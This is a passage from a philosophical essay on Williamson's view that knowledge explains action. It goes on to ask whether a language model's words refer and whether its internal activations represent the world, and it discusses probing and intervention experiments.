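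A higher probability isn't enough to make an explanation better. A description of every atom in the burglar and the house might make his search certain, but it would include the colour of the carpet and much else that made no difference. Williamson therefore also considers how likely the action is when the condition is absent. He combines the two in the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For searching all night (S) and knowing (K) it is

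ρ = [P(S and K) − P(S)P(K)] / √[P(S)(1 − P(S))P(K)(1 − P(K))].

Suppose there are another 100 burglars who have no true belief about a diamond, and that 5 of them search all night anyway. Searching then has a correlation of about 0.82 with knowing and about 0.72 with believing truly. Knowledge's advantage depends on the figures. If the 20 burglars with the bad tip had been as persistent as the others with a true belief, true belief would have been the better predictor, and Williamson accepts that it often is.

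His more everyday example is a visitor who is about to knock on your door while you are tempted to hide. If the visitor knows you are in, your silence probably won't change his mind, and he will take offence. If he merely believes it, however confidently, he may decide he was wrong and leave without a grudge.

### Replacing knowledge with more beliefs

The burglar with the bad tip believes that the diamond is under the bed, and the burglar who knows presumably doesn't. This is a difference inside their heads, so we could predict which of them is likely to leave early from a fuller account of their beliefs alone.

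Williamson can change the example so that the burglar relies on no false belief. Suppose a forged letter in the desk says the owner sold the diamond last week. Williamson holds that such misleading evidence can prevent a true belief from being knowledge even before the burglar finds it. Two burglars could then have the same internal mental states, but only the one in the house without the letter would know the diamond was there. An internalist will reply that the letter explains the difference. Williamson expects he could answer every such proposal with a new example, just as philosophers have kept finding counterexamples to definitions of knowledge.

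Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, suggest that true belief that will survive scrutiny could replace knowledge in all these examples. They point out that if the visitor still believes you are in after he has thought it over, he will be just as cross whether or not he knows it. Knowledge predicts his reaction only because it makes his belief more likely to last, so we could cite a belief that will last instead. This might even predict better than knowledge, since people who know something can forget it or talk themselves out of it.

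Explaining an action by saying that a belief *will* survive may seem illegitimate, because it describes the cause by what happens later. Magnus and Cohen reply that the belief survives before the visitor gets angry, early enough to help cause his anger. They add that whatever will make the belief last is already present when he knocks, and that a theory of how beliefs persist could describe it.

Kipper (2018) proposes more simply, in *Acting on true belief*, that the best explanation of the burglar's long search is that he believed there was a diamond in the house when he entered and kept believing it all night. According to Logins's report of the argument in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, this *continuous belief* correlates with the search better than the burglar's initial knowledge does. It also correlates better than knowledge that lasts all night, because there are more ways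 to lose knowledge than to lose belief. Kipper concedes that Williamson's explanation is better if we consider only facts that hold before the search begins, but denies that this makes knowledge a mental state.

### Logins's defence

Logins thinks that Magnus and Cohen's proposal faces a dilemma. If a belief that will survive scrutiny is just a stubborn one, the proposal doesn't cover ordinary burglars, who can know about the diamond and still be willing to change their minds. If it is a belief that would survive whatever honest inquiry found, it seems to be the same thing as knowledge.

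There seems to be a third possibility, which is that a burglar with the bad tip might happen to leave the bed until last, so that his belief survives the night although he is neither stubborn nor well informed. But this brings out a different weakness in the proposal. If we ask what about the burglar at the front door led to such a long search, it isn't very informative to hear that his belief was going to last. Magnus and Cohen say that a theory of persistence could fill in the details, but they don't provide one, and "he knew" already partly explains why the belief lasted.

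Logins objects to Kipper that two things that happen together can be highly correlated without one causing the other. Someone might digest lunch throughout an afternoon walk, but the digestion doesn't cause the walk. Kipper's argument would also make initial *beliefs* useless, since a belief that lasts through an action will always correlate with it better than the belief the person started with.

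The comparison with digestion isn't quite fair, because the burglar's belief at midnight plausibly helps cause his searching at one o'clock. Kipper and Williamson seem to be explaining different things. The continuing belief explains why the burglar was still searching at each moment, and the initial knowledge explains why the belief was likely to continue. Williamson can be right about the knowledge without denying that the belief explains the searching, but that role for belief gives internalists some support.

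Logins suggests that knowledge makes beliefs last because it is resilient to contrary evidence. If some burglars know that the diamond is there and others merely believe it truly, and they all find modest evidence against it, such as an empty safe, those who know are more likely to keep their belief. Logins also points out that the visitor's taking offence is an emotion, not an action, so knowledge might be needed to explain emotions even if it weren't needed to explain actions.

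Logins also draws tentatively on experiments by John Turri. Participants read about Laurie and judged whether she would say that Josh was in the apartment, whether she believed it and whether she knew it. Their predictions of what she would say were more closely related to their judgements about knowledge than to those about belief. This is good evidence about how people predict behaviour but weaker evidence about what causes it, since people might rely on "she knows" as a shortcut.

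Molyneux (2007), in *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality*, argues the opposite, that broad mental states have no effects of their own. According to Logins, in one of Molyneux's variations on the story, someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that there is a diamond in the house, but he still searches all night. In another, a physical duplicate replaces the burglar on his way to the house. The duplicate has never had any contact with the house, but he ransacks it too.

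Logins replies that knowledge can explain many searches without explaining all of them. That is fair, but the case of the missing diamond shows that we can explain this search without knowledge. The burglar persists because he has good grounds for believing the diamond is in the house and finds nothing there to undermine them, and both can be true even if the diamond is gone. The diamond's presence does help explain why he left with it in the morning.

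### Prime and composite conditions

Internalists have a general reason to expect a replacement for knowledge. It seems that the burglar's knowledge must consist of something in him together with something outside him. Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, calls this the "factoring" approach, and McGinn's two-part view applies it to content. Williamson argues that most ordinary mental states can't be split this way.

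Like narrow content, a *narrow* condition depends only on the person's internal state, while an *environmental* condition depends only on everything outside her. A *composite* condition is a narrow condition and an environmental condition joined by "and". Having a headache while it is raining is probably composite. A *prime* condition is one that isn't composite.

Williamson explains his test with colours and shapes. Suppose a black sphere and a white cube share a property. If the property consists of having one of certain colours and one of certain shapes, black must be among the colours and cube among the shapes, so a black cube must have the property too. If a black cube lacks it, the property does not consist of such a combination.

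One of his examples concerns a person who hears from two informants that an election was rigged. It works just as well with a burglar who hears about the diamond from a maid and a gardener:

| Case | Whom the burglar trusts | Who is trustworthy | Does he know about the diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The maid | The maid | Yes |
| B | The gardener | The gardener | Yes |
| C | The maid, as in A | The gardener, as in B | No |

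In case C the burglar's inner state is the same as in A, and everything outside him is the same as in B. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that knowing about the diamond is composite, so that it consists of a narrow condition N and an environmental condition E.
2. The burglar knows in case A, so N holds in A. It therefore holds in C too, where he is the same inside.
3. He knows in case B, so E holds in B. It therefore holds in C too, where his surroundings are the same.
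4. So N and E both hold in C, and he must know about the diamond there.
5. But in C he trusts only the unreliable informant, so he doesn't know.
6. So knowing about the diamond isn't composite.

Few people thought that knowledge was purely inner, so the argument threatens McGinn's two-part view only if it also works for belief. Williamson imagines animals called schmigers that look just like tigers. In case A, a woman remembers meeting tigers in the mountains and has forgotten the schmigers she met in the jungle. In case B, the tigers live in the jungle and the schmigers in the mountains, and she remembers only the jungle animals. In both cases she believes that tigers growl. Case C combines her memories from A with the world of B, so the mountain animals she remembers are schmigers, and her belief is about them rather than tigers. Believing that tigers growl is therefore prime as well.

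The argument requires case C to be possible, but a person's surroundings here include her past, and the laws of nature might not allow every inner state to occur with every past. Williamson answers that internalists need such combinations too. For example, Fodor's test for sameness of causal powers requires us to imagine one person's inner state in another person's surroundings.

### Where critics resist

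If the argument works, we can't recover a belief about tigers by adding a separate fact about the world to an inner state. Magnus and Cohen accept this but call it "at best, a Pyrrhic victory", because a careful two-part theorist never said that the parts were separate. Such a theorist says that the woman has an inner representation that plays the role of a belief, and that *this same representation* means that tigers growl. In case C, the representation she relies on comes from schmigers, so the theorist can agree with Williamson that she has no belief about tigers. Anthony Brueckner had made a similar objection about knowledge in 2002.

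This seems to be a good defence of the two-part view, as Williamson's own comparison with a ship helps to show. Being anchored to the seabed is also prime, since a chain on board and a seabed below are not enough unless the chain connects them. But we can still explain why the ship doesn't drift by describing the chain, the seabed and the connection. Similarly, an internalist can describe the inner state, the animals and the causal link between them.

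Other critics question the test itself. Ruben (2020), in *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination*, argues that Williamson switches between general and specific versions of the conditions. The narrow condition in the table could be that the burglar trusts the maid, or only that he trusts somebody. Williamson can answer that neither version gives the internalist what they need. The burglar knows in case B without trusting the maid, and in case C he doesn't know even though he trusts somebody and somebody is trustworthy.

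*Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004) raises the possibility that instances of the same belief divide into inner and outer parts in different ways. The inner part of the woman's belief about tigers might differ between case A and case B. Williamson allows that a mental state could be equivalent to a long list of matching inner and outer conditions. He objects that such a list would explain little, because our only reason to group its items would be that they are all cases of the same belief.

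That leaves generality as the main point in Williamson's favour. Drayson illustrates it with a man who has food poisoning. "His chicken was undercooked" is a better explanation than one that also lists the beans, beets and bacon, because he would have been ill without them. "He knew there was a diamond" likewise leaves out details of the burglar's brain and the house that made no difference. But Drayson mentions Stephen Yablo's worry that explanations by knowledge may be *too* general, and Molyneux's point that an explanation may gain in one respect what it loses in another. One can also reject Williamson's test but keep his conclusion about explanation. *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009) argues that knowing and remembering are composite states but still have distinctive roles in explaining behaviour.

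### How far the moderate claim holds

Williamson's case of seeing water tests the moderate claim better than the burglar case does, because it doesn't depend on disputed judgements about who knows what. Suppose a thirsty woman is walking across a hot plain. If she sees a lake, she will probably drink soon. If she is in the same inner state but sees a mirage, she probably won't, so her inner state alone doesn't explain why she gets a drink.

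Adding that there is a lake ahead isn't enough either. A device over her eyes might hide the lake and, by chance, send her eyes the same light the lake would. She would have the right inner state, and the water would be there, but she couldn't keep it in sight and correct her steps as she walked. When she really sees the lake, light from the water guides her until she reaches it. That connection explains why her inner state keeps matching her surroundings, which would otherwise be a series of coincidences.

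Neither narrow content alone nor narrow content plus a separate list of facts about the plain can explain such a success, and to that extent the moderate claim is right. An internalist can still add the connection to her explanation and deny that it belongs to psychology. She then agrees with Williamson about what got the woman to the lake and disagrees only about how much of it to call mental.

But the evidence supports less than many externalists want. As with the glass on the table, the chemistry makes no difference, since a lake of XYZ would have guided her just as well. A burglar who knew that a house contained a perfect imitation diamond, and who came from a place where people called such stones "diamonds", would search just as persistently. So these examples show the value of being connected to whatever one is dealing with, but not of distinguishing beliefs about water from beliefs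 about XYZ.

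## Whether a language model's words refer to things

A woman who sees a lake can keep it in view and correct her steps as she walks towards it. A language model trained only on text has had no such contact with lakes, but it can print the sentence "There is a lake ahead." We can ask whether the printed word "lake" refers to lakes before asking whether anything inside the model is about them. The answer determines whether the sentence is a claim, true or false depending on what lies ahead, or only looks like one.

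Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that whether a model's words refer has practical consequences. Suppose a model writes a biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano that includes the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna." Readers will want to call this false. But if "Peano" in the model's sentence refers to nobody, they can call it false only under an interpretation they supply themselves.

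### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known sceptical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and can talk only through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

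The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things about A's inventions. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't work out how to help because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" stands for.

Bender and Koller use "form" for the marks and sounds of a language without their meaning. Their argument about language models goes roughly like this:

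1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and what speakers intend to communicate by it, which is usually about things outside language.
2. Training text contains only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn what expressions mean.

The third premise is open to dispute. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) observes that the octopus argument relies on the unstated premise that syntax alone is not enough for meaning, an empirical claim that might be false. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) gives some evidence that patterns in text can reveal facts about meaning that nobody wrote into it. Researchers have represented words as lists of numbers based on which words occur near each other. In one such system, "king" differed from "queen" in roughly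 the same way as "man" from "woman", although no label in the text marked any of these words as masculine or feminine. But a sceptic can accept this and still say that text contains no link between the word "queen" and any queen.

The bear example also makes the argument look stronger than it is. The octopus has heard only two people chatting, whereas developers train models on trillions of words, including advice about bears. A model would probably do better than the octopus, which may have had no answer only because it had heard so little. Bender and Koller can reply that a system could give excellent advice about bears and still have nothing to connect its words with bears.

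Their conclusion is mainly about *learning*. To conclude that a model's words don't refer, we need a further premise:

5. A speaker's word refers to something only if the speaker has learned, through suitable experience or knowledge, what the word is about.

Externalists about language have argued against this premise since the 1970s.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from Putnam. Some ants crossing the sand happen to trace a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but the ants haven't said anything.

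Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet his message is about Peano, which is why it is false. His message refers to Peano, but not because he thinks of Peano as the man whose contemporaries called him "Peano". Following Saul Kripke, we can imagine that everyone called both men "Georg Kreisel" during their lifetimes and that the names we use came later. Luke's message would still be about Peano in that case.

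On Kripke's account, a name refers through a chain of use. Somebody gives a person a name, other people pick it up, and the chain eventually reaches the article and Luke. The ants' pattern has no such chain. Putnam's elm and Twin Earth examples support a similar account of words for kinds of things, since the speakers in them refer to one tree or liquid rather than another without being able to tell the two apart.

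Suppose a model learns from the article that Luke read and prints the same sentence. People wrote the article's words to refer to things, which a sceptic overlooks in saying that the model had access only to form. The words have that history whether or not the model can discover it. Luke can't discover the history of "Peano" by examining his own mind either, and he is wrong about who the name refers to.

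This is a convincing answer to the fifth premise. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way, which they call "a tricky question". Their main evidence is that models seem to take part in ordinary conversation. They treat whether the model itself refers to anything by using those words as a separate question, and leave it aside.

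The last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply through his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably agree that Izzy refers to Peano, although he has never met anyone or touched anything outside the chamber. His case supports the claim that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but it is less helpful for thinking about models, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so we readily assume that he means something by his messages.

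Baggio and Murphy object that the externalist answer covers only a narrow class of words. A chain of use might lead from "Peano" to Peano, but it is hard to say where a chain from "democracy" or "love" would lead. "Here" usually refers to the speaker's location, and a model doesn't seem to have one. They also doubt that the units a model processes can have a history. One system splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and the second piece isn't a word.

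Despite these limits, names and words for kinds are enough to answer the sceptic, who claimed that *no* word could refer on the basis of form alone. The worry about word pieces seems weaker, because Luke's phone also turned his message into numbers before sending it, and "Peano" still referred to Peano when it arrived.

Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it was. An externalist can agree that its words would refer to nothing, because nobody ever used those trails to refer to anything.

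### Whether somebody has to intend it

Kripke himself didn't think a chain of causes was enough. He wrote that someone who picks up a name must also intend to keep using it for whoever the previous speaker meant. Suppose I name my pet aardvark "Napoleon" because I like the sound of it. The name reached me through the usual chain, but I am not using it to talk about the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require some intention, but think it would have to be a modest one. At most, a speaker has to intend her word to refer to whatever it refers to in her community. If she instead had to intend it to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, Luke would have referred to Gödel. Small children presumably intend to refer to what their community does without having any idea of a speech community, so the intention must be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can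 have such intentions, but warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that without intentions the history of a word doesn't generally explain its reference. His argument relies on the idea that an explanation tells us why one thing happened *rather than* another. Paresis, for example, is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only about one in ten of them do. "John had untreated syphilis" explains why John got paresis and José, who never had syphilis, did not. It doesn't explain why John got it and another man with untreated syphilis did not.

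We can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ by saying that people on Earth have used the word around H2O and never around XYZ. But this doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than *oxygen*, because wherever there was H2O there was oxygen too. We might add that speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure H2O and not for pure oxygen. But a chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept impurities, while one studying isotopes may need something more specific than H2O. To pick out the right uses, speakers seem to need just the kind of beliefs and abilities that the simple appeal to history was supposed to avoid.

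The example makes it doubtful that causes alone first give a word its reference, but whether it creates a problem for someone who borrows the word is less clear. Perhaps the people who first used "water" had intentions that settled whether they were naming a liquid or one of its ingredients. If so, Luke doesn't have to settle it again when he reads about water, and a model might not have to either. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the necessary intentions, or if borrowing a word doesn't require deferring to others, but he doubts that either condition holds.

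Two philosophers have tried to show that language models can meet one of these conditions or can refer without meeting it. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention that Kripke required to keep a speaker's use of a name consistent with earlier use. Engineers build models to reproduce patterns in their training text, so a model will go on using "Peano" as the people who wrote the text did.

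But suppose a user tells a model that her aardvark is called Napoleon and then asks what to feed Napoleon. The model should follow her use of the name, not the historians'. Models usually manage this, and Koch could say that they are also designed to continue the conversation in front of them. But then "reproducing patterns" no longer determines which earlier use the model is continuing, and that is one of the things Kripke's intention was supposed to determine.

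Pepp (2025) drops the requirement. Millière and Buckner report that she appeals to cases where people refer to something involuntarily, and to the way children use language, to argue that someone can pass on a reference by repeating a word mechanically. The aardvark example fits this view better than it might seem to, because giving "Napoleon" a new bearer may require an intention even if keeping the old one doesn't. But the view also implies that a parrot that has learned to squawk "Napoleon" may be referring to the emperor, or at least producing a word that does, which many people will find hard to accept.

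### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that intentions are essential to meaning and that models don't have them. They support the first claim with cases of ambiguity. Sita notices something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though no listener would have guessed it.

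They extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to settle which language a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. The speaker doesn't have to think about this consciously, because the intention can be implicit. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and what a person says. For example, Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and the animal one led her to say it.

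Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases is less helpful to them. Sita overhears "a bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. The original speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report, and they agree that she probably doesn't know what the report means. They think such cases are rare among people. People usually have their own reasons for choosing one meaning, but a model might be in Sita's position nearly all the time.

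Their second claim, that models lack the intentions, rests on how models work:

- A program splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind it is about.
- Engineers can train the same type of network on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network shows that its numbers stand for words.
- Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one.

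The first point holds only for the start of the process. At every layer, a model uses the surrounding tokens to revise each token's list of numbers. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study in which Coenen and colleagues found that the model BERT represents the different senses of an ambiguous word in different regions. So a model may well have one inner state for "bat" in sentences about caves and another in sentences about cricket, and the difference may affect what it prints. This resembles the implicit difference between Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that neither state is *about* an animal or a piece of wood, but then their objection no longer depends on ambiguity.

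The second point is correct, but similar cells process sight and hearing in the human brain, and the brain can still deal with words. The third point comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it is an inference from how a model learned to what it does.

If a model's outputs are meaningless, we also need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. When a model answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat is a mammal", we take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant. This describes how readers interpret the output, but they interpret people's ambiguous sentences in much the same way, so it doesn't show that the output had no meaning for them to get right.

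### Books, photocopies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how words might refer to things even if the machine that produced them intended nothing. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and it still does in every printed copy of the book. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the name on the photocopy refers to him too. They call the reference in these copies *derivative* because it depends on the biographer's.

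A language model mostly prints sentences that nobody has written before, so it isn't simply copying. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a library and prints them in a row. Each word refers as it did in its source, but even if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564," they think the result isn't really a sentence, because nothing from the library connects the words. Another program swaps one name for another in a sentence it is given, so it might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564." The new sentence is false and quite possibly original, but it has a meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input.

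They suggest that language models preserve intelligibility, which is more demanding than grammar. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. So a new sentence can get from the training text both the reference of its words and whatever makes them intelligible together.

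Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute this with a language they call English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had written the same strings, a model trained on them would have learned the same connections and produced the same output. They conclude that the model responds to statistics, not to intelligibility.

But the example changes only what the text means, not whether it is intelligible, since speakers of English\* understood what they wrote. It is a Twin Earth story about models, and externalists already hold that two speakers can be internally alike and refer to different things. They should therefore expect the words of two such models to refer to different things too.

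### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. They defend the view, then raise a new difficulty for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played an important part in the French Revolution, was involved with the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the reaction that followed.

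"Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have borrowed the reference from earlier uses of the name. In another example, a model draws a picture with typed characters, names its parts and then uses the names to describe the picture. Those parts didn't exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but hadn't established how reliably they do it.

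They considered whether some human intention could supply the missing reference:

| Whose intention might fix the new name? | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training also print text that seems meaningful |
| The people who built the model | Another team might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its words should not differ in meaning |
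| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could happen to produce the same prompt |
| The reader | Readers can understand marks made by the wind equally well, and those mean nothing |

The last suggestion comes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Lederman and Mahowald think it is the best of the four for bibliotechnists.

Lederman and Mahowald prefer to explain the behaviour by supposing that the model *intended* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about her. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. We don't credit an apple with a desire to fall, because gravity explains its fall at least as simply and predicts more. But we do say that a person bought coffee because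 she wanted it, since an explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated and would predict little more. Lederman and Mahowald leave open whether interpretationism is true, but claim that anyone who thinks it might be should count models' use of new names as some evidence that models have such attitudes.

The Robespierre case seems weaker evidence than Lederman and Mahowald suggest. People often introduce a name by description, as the police might call an unknown thief "the Fox". The facts in the model's story pick out Robespierre, and the words in those facts, such as "Committee of Public Safety", could all have borrowed their reference in the ordinary way. The new name might then refer to Robespierre because the story describes him. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that something must connect the name to the description, as the police's intention does for "the Fox". It is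 also hard to tell from the story whether the model had chosen anyone before it began, or just kept adding facts that fitted the ones already printed.

The pictures are harder to explain away, because the model can make a part, name it and later use the name correctly. Millière and Buckner report that Pepp offers an explanation that doesn't require full intentions. She suggests a more primitive capacity for "basic reference", the ability to have a particular object in mind before having any language for it. A model might do this by processing its inputs and earlier outputs.

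If that is right, a model can name things without having propositional attitudes, but something in the model still has to single out the object. Interpretationists look for evidence of this in patterns of behaviour, and Pepp's suggestion is about the processing that produces the behaviour, but neither kind of evidence comes from the history of the word.

### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded to Bender and Koller differently in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They applied the idea that meaning lies in conceptual role, and argued that a model can learn what a word means by learning how it relates to other words. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and it is hard to point to what "justice" refers to. People reason with these concepts when they write, so their text contains plenty of evidence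 about how the concepts are connected.

If this is right, the octopus may have learned some meanings, and the second premise is false because text contains more than form. As with people, the proposal is most plausible for logical words such as "and", because a model can reliably follow the pattern of inference that goes with the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND-gate, an electrical component, follows the same pattern. It outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and 1 can stand for "on", "bright" or a high voltage. The pattern means *and* only if its inputs are claims that can be true or false. This is a fair warning against inferring meaning from a small pattern. But a model uses "and" in sentences that also follow thousands of other patterns, which no electrical gate does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that these sentences make claims because of their earlier argument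 about intentions, so the AND-gate example adds little for anyone who rejected that argument.

The general difficulties with conceptual role remain, including Block's doubt about whether it is content at all. Millière and Buckner mention two more that apply particularly to models. First, Block thought of conceptual role as connecting what a thinker senses with what she does, and a text-only model has nothing straightforwardly like sensing or acting. Second, statistical connections between words only make one word more or less likely to follow another, so it is unclear whether they amount to inferences, which can be right or wrong.

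Søgaard argues that relations between words can lead to reference. Researchers have matched words across two languages by comparing the patterns among each language's words, without a dictionary or translated text. Søgaard thinks this would have been impossible if the systems had learned only relations among words. The success does suggest that the patterns reflect something that speakers of both languages deal with. But matching English with German still connects words only with other words. The same method would match the English of Earth perfectly with the English of Twin Earth, pairing "water" with "water" even though the two words refer to different liquids.

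Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they deny that reference is the main part of meaning. But then we can't use their proposal to determine whether a model's "water" refers to water. The chain of use seems better suited to that.

### A word that refers and explains nothing

Suppose a hiker buys a guidebook containing the sentence "The water in this spring is safe to drink." "Water" in her copy refers to H2O, and the sentence is false if the spring is polluted. The printing press put the word there because of the shape of a plate and the supply of ink. Neither the press nor the book uses any information about springs. The author wrote the sentence because of what he believed, and the hiker drinks because of what she comes to believe when she reads it.

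A model's "water" might refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. That would be enough to make its sentences true or false, and worth checking. It wouldn't follow that the model printed "The tap gives water" because it had some internal state about taps or water. Lederman and Mahowald rely on this distinction when they accept that photocopies refer without saying that photocopiers think. If a relation to water explains why the model printed that sentence, the explanation may lie entirely in the writers' experience with taps, or partly in something the model has learned to track. We have to look inside the model to find out which, because the printed word would refer to water either way.

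## Whether states inside a language model represent the world

Before a model prints "The tap gives water", it turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer. Researchers can record all of these numbers, called *activations*, and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. It is harder to say what would make some activations represent water, since they might only be steps in producing the word "water".

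Engineers often call any pattern of activations between input and output a "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with the philosopher William Ramsey that this use is too loose, because it covers everything that plays a causal part in the processing.

### Information, use and function

According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers who try to explain representation in naturalistic terms largely agree on what a state needs in order to represent a feature of its surroundings:

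- **Information:** the state reliably carries information about the feature.
- **Use:** the system relies on that information, so changing the state would change the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is supposed to represent.
- **Function:** the state has the job of carrying the information, so something has gone wrong if it occurs when the feature is absent.

Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

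I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose half the sentences in a collection have singular subjects and half have plural ones. The uncertainty about whether a subject is singular or plural is then 1 bit. If a reading of the model's activations is right 90% of the time for both kinds of subject, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reading carries about 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number.

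One reason for the use condition is that information in this sense is symmetric. Fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, but fire doesn't represent smoke.

The function condition is needed to explain how a state can misrepresent the world. Flies might usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees might sometimes cause it. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies-or-bees and could never be wrong. If instead its function is to respond to flies, it misrepresents the frog's surroundings when a bee causes it. Most theories, including Dretske's and Shea's, say that a state gets its function from a history of selection or learning. Millière and Buckner add that a designer's intentions might supply a function in some artificial systems.

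### Testing the conditions on singular and plural subjects

Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with grammar. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Some pattern of activations might represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

To test whether the activations carry information about the subject's number, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts the number from the activations alone. They train it on sentences with labelled subjects and test it on new ones. If its predictions are still accurate, the activations carry the information.

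A successful probe can be misleading, because a powerful one might compute the answer from information that the model never uses. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a clever friend can follow the clues, that doesn't prove that I could, but if a child can follow them, I probably could too. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes.

A probe may also pick up on the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's LLaMA model. Accuracy on six sets of statements ranged from 72% to 97%. But when they tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found in an encyclopedia.

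Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers change the model's activations. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a more specific test. After the prompt "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, this predicted change is better evidence that the model uses the information than a general drop in performance, which almost any damage to the model might cause.

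Suppose the model mistakenly prints a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the probe classifies the activations as plural. If it does, they can shift the activations towards singular without changing anything else. If the model then prints a singular verb, the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject.

Millière and Buckner point out that this last test depends on a theory of what the state is *supposed* to track. Someone could insist that the state represents "a plural verb is coming", in which case it was correct where we called it mistaken. The measurements would be the same either way, so experiments alone can't establish the function condition.

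In this example, a suitable function is easy to find. Training rewarded the model for predicting the next token, and keeping track of the subject's number helps it predict verbs. But grammatical number is a fact about words, whereas the woman at the tap has a belief about what is in the pipes.

### What could give a state a function concerning things

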